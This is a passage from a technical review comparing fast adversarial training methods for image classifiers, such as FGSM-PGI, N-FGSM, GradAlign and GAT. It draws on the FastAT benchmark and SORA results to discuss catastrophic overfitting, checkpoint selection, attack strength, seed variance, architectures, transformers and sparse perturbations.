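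## Which remedies hold up when tested under the same conditions?

In the FastAT Benchmark of Pan and Yao, the largest controlled comparison, no fast method had both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than PGD training with weight averaging. FGSM-PGI, which penalises differences between two perturbed versions of an image, came close on all three datasets and took under 40% of the time. GAT, which compares predictions for clean and perturbed images, kept more clean accuracy but lost much of its robustness on the two harder datasets. The ranking depends heavily on the settings, the test attack and the random seeds.

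### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 training methods in one codebase: 19 fast methods, and PGD training with and without weight averaging. Public rankings such as RobustBench mix different networks, schedules and amounts of generated data, so a better score there may not be due to the training method. Pan and Yao's benchmark holds these factors fixed. Every method trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, for 100 epochs at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with three random seeds and no extra images.

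Pan and Yao plot accuracy under AutoAttack against training time and look for methods that no other method beats on both. Five methods qualify on CIFAR-10. GAT isn't among them, because LIET, which removes label information from the perturbations, is faster and more robust. But the plot leaves out clean accuracy, and GAT has the highest clean accuracy of any fast method on that dataset.

The same tables also show which fast methods no other fast method beats on both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows these results in bold, with clean accuracy first. Time and memory are for Tiny-ImageNet.

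| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 84.80% / 38.33% | **66.79% / 18.83%** | **59.82% / 11.94%** | 2.6 | 4.58 |
| GAT | **85.10% / 49.15%** | **65.52% / 22.06%** | 57.33% / 11.33% | 4.0 | 6.57 |
| NuAT | **80.98% / 50.10%** | 52.63% / 14.41% | 26.63% / 10.20% | 4.3 | 6.58 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS | 83.55% / 45.35% | **59.60% / 24.86%** | **49.76% / 18.23%** | 3.0 | 21.21 |
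| FGSM-UAP | 80.61% / 49.44% | **57.84% / 25.84%** | **49.39% / 18.90%** | 3.1 | 4.58 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% / 49.89% | **56.61% / 26.29%** | **47.89% / 19.55%** | 3.1 | 18.57 |
| LIET | 80.68% / 49.99% | **50.47% / 26.64%** | **44.80% / 19.88%** | 3.2 | 4.61 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% / 47.77% | 53.22% / 24.86% | 47.50% / 18.79% | 2.3 | 4.56 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% / 47.99% | 54.61% / 25.37% | 45.43% / 17.87% | 10.0 | 6.76 |
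| PGD | 85.35% / 44.33% | 59.11% / 21.44% | 51.37% / 17.04% | 7.9 | 4.47 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% / 50.49% | 57.62% / 26.90% | 48.07% / 19.77% | 7.9 | 4.56 |

SSAT shortens the FGSM step when a shorter one is enough to cause a misclassification. FGSM-UAP starts from a universal perturbation, one that works on many images. FGSM-MEP-CS combines starting points saved from earlier epochs with a penalty on jumps in the loss. FGSM-FUAP, a variant of FGSM-UAP, also qualifies on Tiny-ImageNet, with 48.45% clean accuracy and 19.10% robust accuracy.

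Being unbeaten is a weak requirement, because even an ordinarily trained network would meet it by having the highest clean accuracy. SSAT meets it on two datasets for much the same reason. Methods are better compared by how much robustness they lose for each point of clean accuracy they gain. On CIFAR-100, GAT has 8.9 points more clean accuracy than FGSM-PGI and 4.2 points less robust accuracy, which some users might accept. LIET has 0.35 points more robust accuracy than FGSM-PGI but 6.1 points less clean accuracy, which is a poor trade-off for almost anyone.

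FGSM-UAP may be the best all-round choice in the table for clean accuracy. Compared with averaged PGD, its clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower on CIFAR-10, 0.2 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 points higher on Tiny-ImageNet. Its robust accuracy was about a point lower on all three. FGSM-PGI is slightly more robust but needs four times the memory on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign offers little advantage at this budget, and on Tiny-ImageNet it took longer than the PGD training it is meant to replace.

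### Which PGD result is the fair reference?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods in the comparison have higher accuracy under AutoAttack than plain PGD. But all 19 use averaged weights, and plain PGD does not. With averaging, PGD reaches 50.49%, and none of the fast methods exceeds that.

When one-step training and PGD both use averaging, the argument for one-step training is that it takes less time. On CIFAR-10, GAT took 41% as long as averaged PGD, with clean accuracy 2.7 points higher and robustness 1.3 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET's clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower than averaged PGD's. Its robustness was 0.11 points higher, a difference no larger than the variation between seeds.

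Pan ran his own method under the benchmark's protocol, and it was more robust than averaged PGD by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet. A run took 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD training. These are the best fast results so far, though the lead on CIFAR-100 is small and is partly due to tuning. Pan chose the penalty weights for each dataset by comparing accuracy under AutoAttack, but took the PGD results from the benchmark unchanged. On CIFAR-10, averaged PGD had higher clean accuracy and slightly higher robust accuracy than his method.

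The benchmark does not include two-step PGD, which performs well in other comparisons. Nobody has published results for it with the benchmark's averaging and label smoothing.

### Checkpoint choice

After every epoch, the benchmark measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, and it keeps the network that scores highest. Clean accuracy is not part of this criterion, so when two epochs are almost equally robust, the choice between them is a matter of chance, even if one is two points more accurate on clean images.

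The held-out set for CIFAR-10 has only 1,000 images, so an accuracy of 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. This noise may explain why clean accuracy varies so much more between seeds than robust accuracy. N-FGSM's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.34 points, compared with 0.41 for its accuracy under AutoAttack. For FGSM-CUAP, another variant of FGSM-UAP, the figures were 2.10 and 0.22. Publishing last-epoch results as well would show how much of the variation comes from the selection rule.

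With only three runs, a difference of a point or two in clean accuracy is often not meaningful. LIET is not on the CIFAR-10 list because NuAT scores 0.30 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.11 points higher in robust accuracy, but both gaps are well within the noise.

Choosing a checkpoint also changes what a collapse looks like. Plain FGSM usually ends with high clean accuracy and no robustness, as in *SORA*, where a ResNet-18 reached 85.21% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. In the benchmark, plain FGSM has 69.17% clean and 37.28% robust accuracy, because the checkpoint rule and the averaging together yield a network from before the collapse, when training was far from finished. Low clean accuracy in this benchmark can therefore be a sign of collapse.

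The rule sometimes selects a collapsed network. Pan describes one with 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its FGSM and PGD directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.055. Pan suggests multiplying the selection score by this cosine, which would have rejected the network. This would not catch every collapse, because another collapsed run kept a high cosine of 0.854 on the held-out images.

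### Attack strength

Testing with PGD makes one-step training look more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, LIET leads averaged PGD by 1.8 points under PGD-50 (55.97% against 54.17%) but trails it by half a point under AutoAttack. From PGD-50 to AutoAttack, accuracy fell by about six points for LIET and FGSM-PGI and by less than four for averaged PGD, so a ranking by PGD-50 would favour the two one-step methods by about two points.

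The gap is much wider for ELLE, which penalises departures of the loss from a straight line. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 47.19% under PGD-50 and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points under AutoAttack. If two of the three runs gave nearly equal results, each scored about 47% under AutoAttack and the third scored about 3%. The same calculation for PGD-50 gives 52% for those two runs and 37% for the third, so a network with almost no robustness would have looked only somewhat weak under PGD-50.

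ELLE's clean accuracy is hard to interpret for the same reason. The reported 77.78% is an average, and no single network had both the clean and robust accuracy in ELLE's row. If the collapsed run had the highest clean accuracy, as is usual, the figures are consistent with 88% for that run and about 73% for the others.

The benchmark also includes another strong test, the CR Attack, whose results are within about 0.1 points of AutoAttack's for most methods on CIFAR-10. A large gap between the two usually indicates a problem. For example, NuAT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 21.63% under PGD-50, 17.66% under the CR Attack and 14.41% under AutoAttack.

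For healthy networks, the choice of attack changes the level of robust accuracy more than it changes which images are vulnerable. Pan measured how far 16 healthy networks agreed on which of 500 images withstand AutoAttack. The average rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Ranking the images by their difficulty when clean already gave 0.79, so the methods tested seem to protect much the same easy images. For a collapsed network, the correlation fell to 0.386.

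### Do the shared settings suit every method?

Using the same settings for every method is fair only if those settings suit every method. *SORA* can help check whether the benchmark's settings do, because it also compares many methods in one codebase, with three seeds, but does not combine label smoothing and averaging as the benchmark does. The table shows the methods that both comparisons ran with a ResNet-18 at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

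| Method | CIFAR-10, benchmark | CIFAR-10, *SORA* | CIFAR-100, benchmark | CIFAR-100, *SORA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 78.59% / 47.77% | 78.91% / 43.96% | 53.22% / 24.86% | 53.26% / 21.81% |
| GradAlign | 79.39% / 47.99% | 82.40% / 42.49% | 54.61% / 25.37% | 57.24% / 20.97% |
| ZeroGrad | 75.85% / 45.94% | 80.74% / 42.61% | 57.25% / 25.00% | 56.22% / 20.96% |
| ELLE | 77.78% / 32.46% | 83.30% / 40.33% | 47.48% / 21.21% | 57.53% / 19.69% |
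| NuAT | 80.98% / 50.10% | 84.32% / 18.60% | 52.63% / 14.41% | 49.28% / 22.19% |
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% / 43.09% | 78.90% / 14.15% | 49.00% / 21.42% | 50.51% / 0.00% |

N-FGSM had almost the same clean accuracy in both comparisons, but its robust accuracy was three to four points higher in the benchmark. Averaging, smoothing and a different schedule together seem to have improved its robustness without lowering its clean accuracy. That gain is larger than the difference between N-FGSM and GradAlign in either comparison, so the shared additions mattered more than the choice between these two remedies.

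NuAT's results in the benchmark and in *SORA* conflict on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it is the most robust fast method in the benchmark, but the spread between seeds in *SORA* implies that two of its three runs collapsed. On CIFAR-100, NuAT fails in the benchmark, but in *SORA*, which used a lower penalty weight, it had the highest robust accuracy of the one-step methods, though its clean accuracy was four points lower than N-FGSM's. The benchmark failure is therefore probably due to tuning and is weak evidence against nuclear-norm penalties in general.

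GAT may have the opposite problem. Its clean accuracy is 4.6 points higher in the benchmark than in its original paper, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.9 points higher. Label smoothing could partly explain this. GAT penalises the squared change in the class probabilities, and smoothed labels keep these changes smaller. If an attack on CIFAR-10 swaps the probabilities of the true class (64%) and another class (4%), the penalty is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, compared with 2 for a fully confident network.

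A given weight therefore has less effect, and it would have even less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where networks are less confident. GAT's results fit this pattern. On both datasets, its clean accuracy is far higher than FGSM-PGI's and its robust accuracy is far lower. Retraining GAT with a larger weight on these datasets would test the explanation.

Pan is also the first author of LIET and the FGSM-UAP methods. There is no sign that he favoured them, but when a group chooses the shared settings for a comparison that includes its own methods, those settings are more likely to suit them. The same concern applies to *SORA*, which compares its own method with others, including ZeroGrad and MultiGrad, which one of its authors had worked on.

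### How much can three runs show?

If a method collapses with probability p in each run, the chance that none of n runs collapses is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.53 and four runs, this is 0.47⁴, or about 5%. Four runs without a collapse therefore rule out only collapse rates above 53% at 95% confidence. Pan's caution about his own four CIFAR-10 runs is based on this calculation.

The benchmark's three seeds rule out even less:

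| Runs without a collapse | Highest collapse rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 36 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |

A method that collapses in half of its runs would still complete three runs without collapsing one time in eight, so some of the 19 methods may have good results by luck.

Pooling runs from different datasets and networks can help show how reliably a remedy prevents collapse, if collapse rates are similar across them. FGSM-PGI shows no sign of collapse in its nine benchmark runs. N-FGSM shows none in 36 runs in *SORA*, which cover four networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, making it one of the better-tested remedies at 8/255. Pooling can still hide one combination of dataset and network where a remedy often collapses. If N-FGSM collapsed half the time in one of these twelve settings, all three of its runs there could still have survived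 by chance.

Averages can also hide how many runs failed. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, *SORA* reports a mean clean accuracy of 33.03% for AAER, the penalty for failed attacks, with a standard deviation of 32.56 points. These figures match two runs at 10%, the accuracy of a network that always picks the same class, and one at 79.1%. *SORA* also reports 43.96% accuracy for AAER under AutoAttack, which is impossible for the same three networks because it exceeds their clean accuracy. With the failed runs included, it should be about 21%.

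The benchmark has a similar gap, with no row for AAER in its Tiny-ImageNet table. Pan later reported the result as 8.74%, with a standard deviation of 11.65 points. These figures would fit two runs, one at 17.0% and the other at 0.5%, the accuracy of a model that always picks the same one of the 200 classes. Listing every run separately would take little space, and readers wouldn't have to infer the results.

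### Where each family has worked

The benchmark tests a single perturbation budget, 8/255, so it can't show the value of remedies meant for larger ones. In its original paper, AAER prevented catastrophic overfitting in FGSM-RS at 16/255, but in the benchmark, adding it to N-FGSM slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Evidence on larger budgets and longer training comes mostly from the papers that introduced each method.

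| Family | Has worked | Has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalties | GradAlign on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 with a tuned weight; ELLE on CIFAR-10 at 26/255 over 200 epochs | GradAlign on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-28-10; ELLE with the same network in one codebase |
| Strong noise | N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 over short schedules, and on ImageNet at 6/255 | N-FGSM over 200 epochs, from 18/255 on CIFAR-10 and from 8/255 on SVHN |
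| Consistency penalties | FGSM-PGI on all three benchmark datasets at 8/255 over 100 epochs | FGSM-PGI on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 over 110 epochs; NuAT with its usual weight on datasets with many classes |
| Adaptive steps | SORA at 8/255 with four networks, and on medical images | ZeroGrad with WideResNet-28-10; ATAS at 12/255 and above |
| Schedules | FGSM followed by PGD at 8/255, with networks up to WideResNet-34-10; resets to averaged weights at 8/255 over 100 epochs | Short FGSM-RS schedules at 16/255; resets with plain FGSM |

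Long training with a large perturbation budget is the hardest combination. The evidence in this setting is strongest for ELLE, although both ELLE and PGD training had low clean accuracy.

### The network can decide whether training collapses

Small changes to the network can make a stable method unstable. *SORA* kept the settings fixed and trained four networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PreActResNet-18 differs from ResNet-18 mainly in the order of operations inside each block. SENet-18 adds small units that rescale the channels. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

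| Method | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 82.61% / 42.48% | 78.90% / 14.15% | 77.91% / 27.49% | 84.12% / 0.00% |
| ZeroGrad | 80.92% / 43.05% | 80.74% / 42.61% | 81.83% / 14.32% | 81.66% / 0.00% |
| NuAT | 75.09% / 45.90% | 84.32% / 18.60% | 86.39% / 10.53% | 86.53% / 7.13% |
| GradAlign | 82.40% / 42.49% | 82.40% / 42.49% | 82.75% / 42.41% | 85.72% / 43.63% |
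| N-FGSM | 79.05% / 43.95% | 78.91% / 43.96% | 79.44% / 43.93% | 82.54% / 45.26% |
| SORA | 79.90% / 43.83% | 79.68% / 43.97% | 80.17% / 43.82% | 83.44% / 44.96% |
| PGD-2 | 83.78% / 42.30% | 83.78% / 42.24% | 84.28% / 42.72% | 87.27% / 42.69% |
| PGD-10 | 79.37% / 46.15% | 79.17% / 46.46% | 79.62% / 46.42% | 83.34% / 47.17% |

The spread between seeds implies that FGSM-RS collapsed in none of three runs with PreActResNet-18, two of three with ResNet-18, one of three with SENet-18 and all three with WideResNet-28-10. Testing only PreActResNet-18 would have missed these collapses. NuAT looks like the most robust one-step method on PreActResNet-18 but fails on the other three networks, while its clean accuracy rises by nine to eleven points.

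GradAlign, N-FGSM and SORA were stable on all four networks. GradAlign kept the most clean accuracy of the three, roughly three points more than N-FGSM, but its robust accuracy was about 1.5 points lower than N-FGSM's. GradAlign was not stable on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-28-10, where it averaged 7.74% accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD-2 had higher clean accuracy than all three methods on every network, and its robust accuracy was close to GradAlign's.

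### ImageNet

Neither of these comparisons includes the full ImageNet dataset, so the ImageNet evidence comes from separate papers with different settings. Wong and colleagues clearly showed with FGSM-RS that one-step training works at 2/255. At 4/255, FGSM-PGI came close to Shafahi and colleagues' two-step PGD on both clean and robust accuracy, but at 16/255 all the fast methods that Zhao and colleagues tested failed. Most of the positive results come from tests against PGD alone, which is a serious weakness because PGD tests greatly overestimated the robustness of some methods on smaller datasets.

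ImageNet-100 is a substitute that needs less compute. Tong (2024), in *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, reports that TDAT's softened labels improved robust accuracy on it by 1.26 points over other fast methods, again under PGD. SORA and N-FGSM were compared on ImageNet-100 using one run of each. SORA led by 7.9 points in clean accuracy, which would be unusually large for a difference between seeds, and by 3.0 points under AutoAttack, which might not be.

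### Vision transformers

Vision transformers seem less prone to collapse, at least on small photographs. *SORA* trained a small transformer, ViT-Small, once with each method on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.95% | 0.00% |
| FGSM | 38.04% | 21.91% |
| N-FGSM | 36.56% | 21.52% |
| SORA | 37.48% | 21.71% |
| FGSM-RS | 42.71% | 22.21% |
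| GradAlign | 43.42% | 21.93% |
| ELLE | 45.02% | 22.05% |
| PGD-2 | 45.70% | 22.21% |
| NuAT | 58.39% | 16.81% |

Plain FGSM did not collapse on this transformer, so there was no collapse for the remedies to prevent. Apart from NuAT, all the adversarially trained networks had nearly the same robustness, but their clean accuracy differed by up to nine percentage points. Similarly, on CIFAR-100, N-FGSM reached 22.53% clean accuracy and PGD-2 reached 29.08%, with almost equal robustness. N-FGSM and SORA don't clip their perturbations to the budget, and the larger perturbations may make the task too hard for a network that already performs poorly. FGSM-RS or PGD-2 is the better choice for this transformer.

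These transformers are weak because they need far more data than CIFAR-10 provides, so the results may not carry over to large or pretrained ones. Transformers can also collapse. On medical images, most one-step methods left the same transformer with little robustness.

### Sparse perturbations

All these results are for attacks that can change each colour value only by a limited amount. A sparse attack can change only a few pixels, say 20 of the 1,024 in a CIFAR image, but by any amount. Researchers call this an ℓ0 limit because it restricts the number of changed pixels, not the size of the changes.

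Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l₀ Bounded Perturbations*, found that fast methods designed for other perturbation limits could not properly deal with catastrophic overfitting under an l₀ limit, which caps the number of pixels an attack can change. They trace the overfitting to one-step attacks choosing the wrong pixels. Under the usual l∞ limit, FGSM changes every colour value and only has to choose whether to raise or lower each one. An l₀ attack must also choose which pixels to change, and a single gradient is a poor guide to that.

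The shape of the permitted set adds to the difficulty. If two sparse perturbations each change 20 pixels and have none in common, their midpoint changes 40, which breaks the limit. An attack therefore can't move smoothly from one choice of pixels to another. Ordinary perturbations don't have this problem, because the midpoint of any two within the budget is also within the budget.

Zhong and colleagues also found that the loss is more rugged under an ℓ0 limit than under the more common ones. Training with several budgets helped the attack somewhat but made training unstable. They prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap to multi-step training by smoothing the loss with soft labels and a TRADES-style loss, which balances clean accuracy against robustness. Smoothing is therefore the one idea with support under both kinds of limit, although specific penalties that work under the common limits,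 such as GradAlign, would need to be tested again under an ℓ0 limit.
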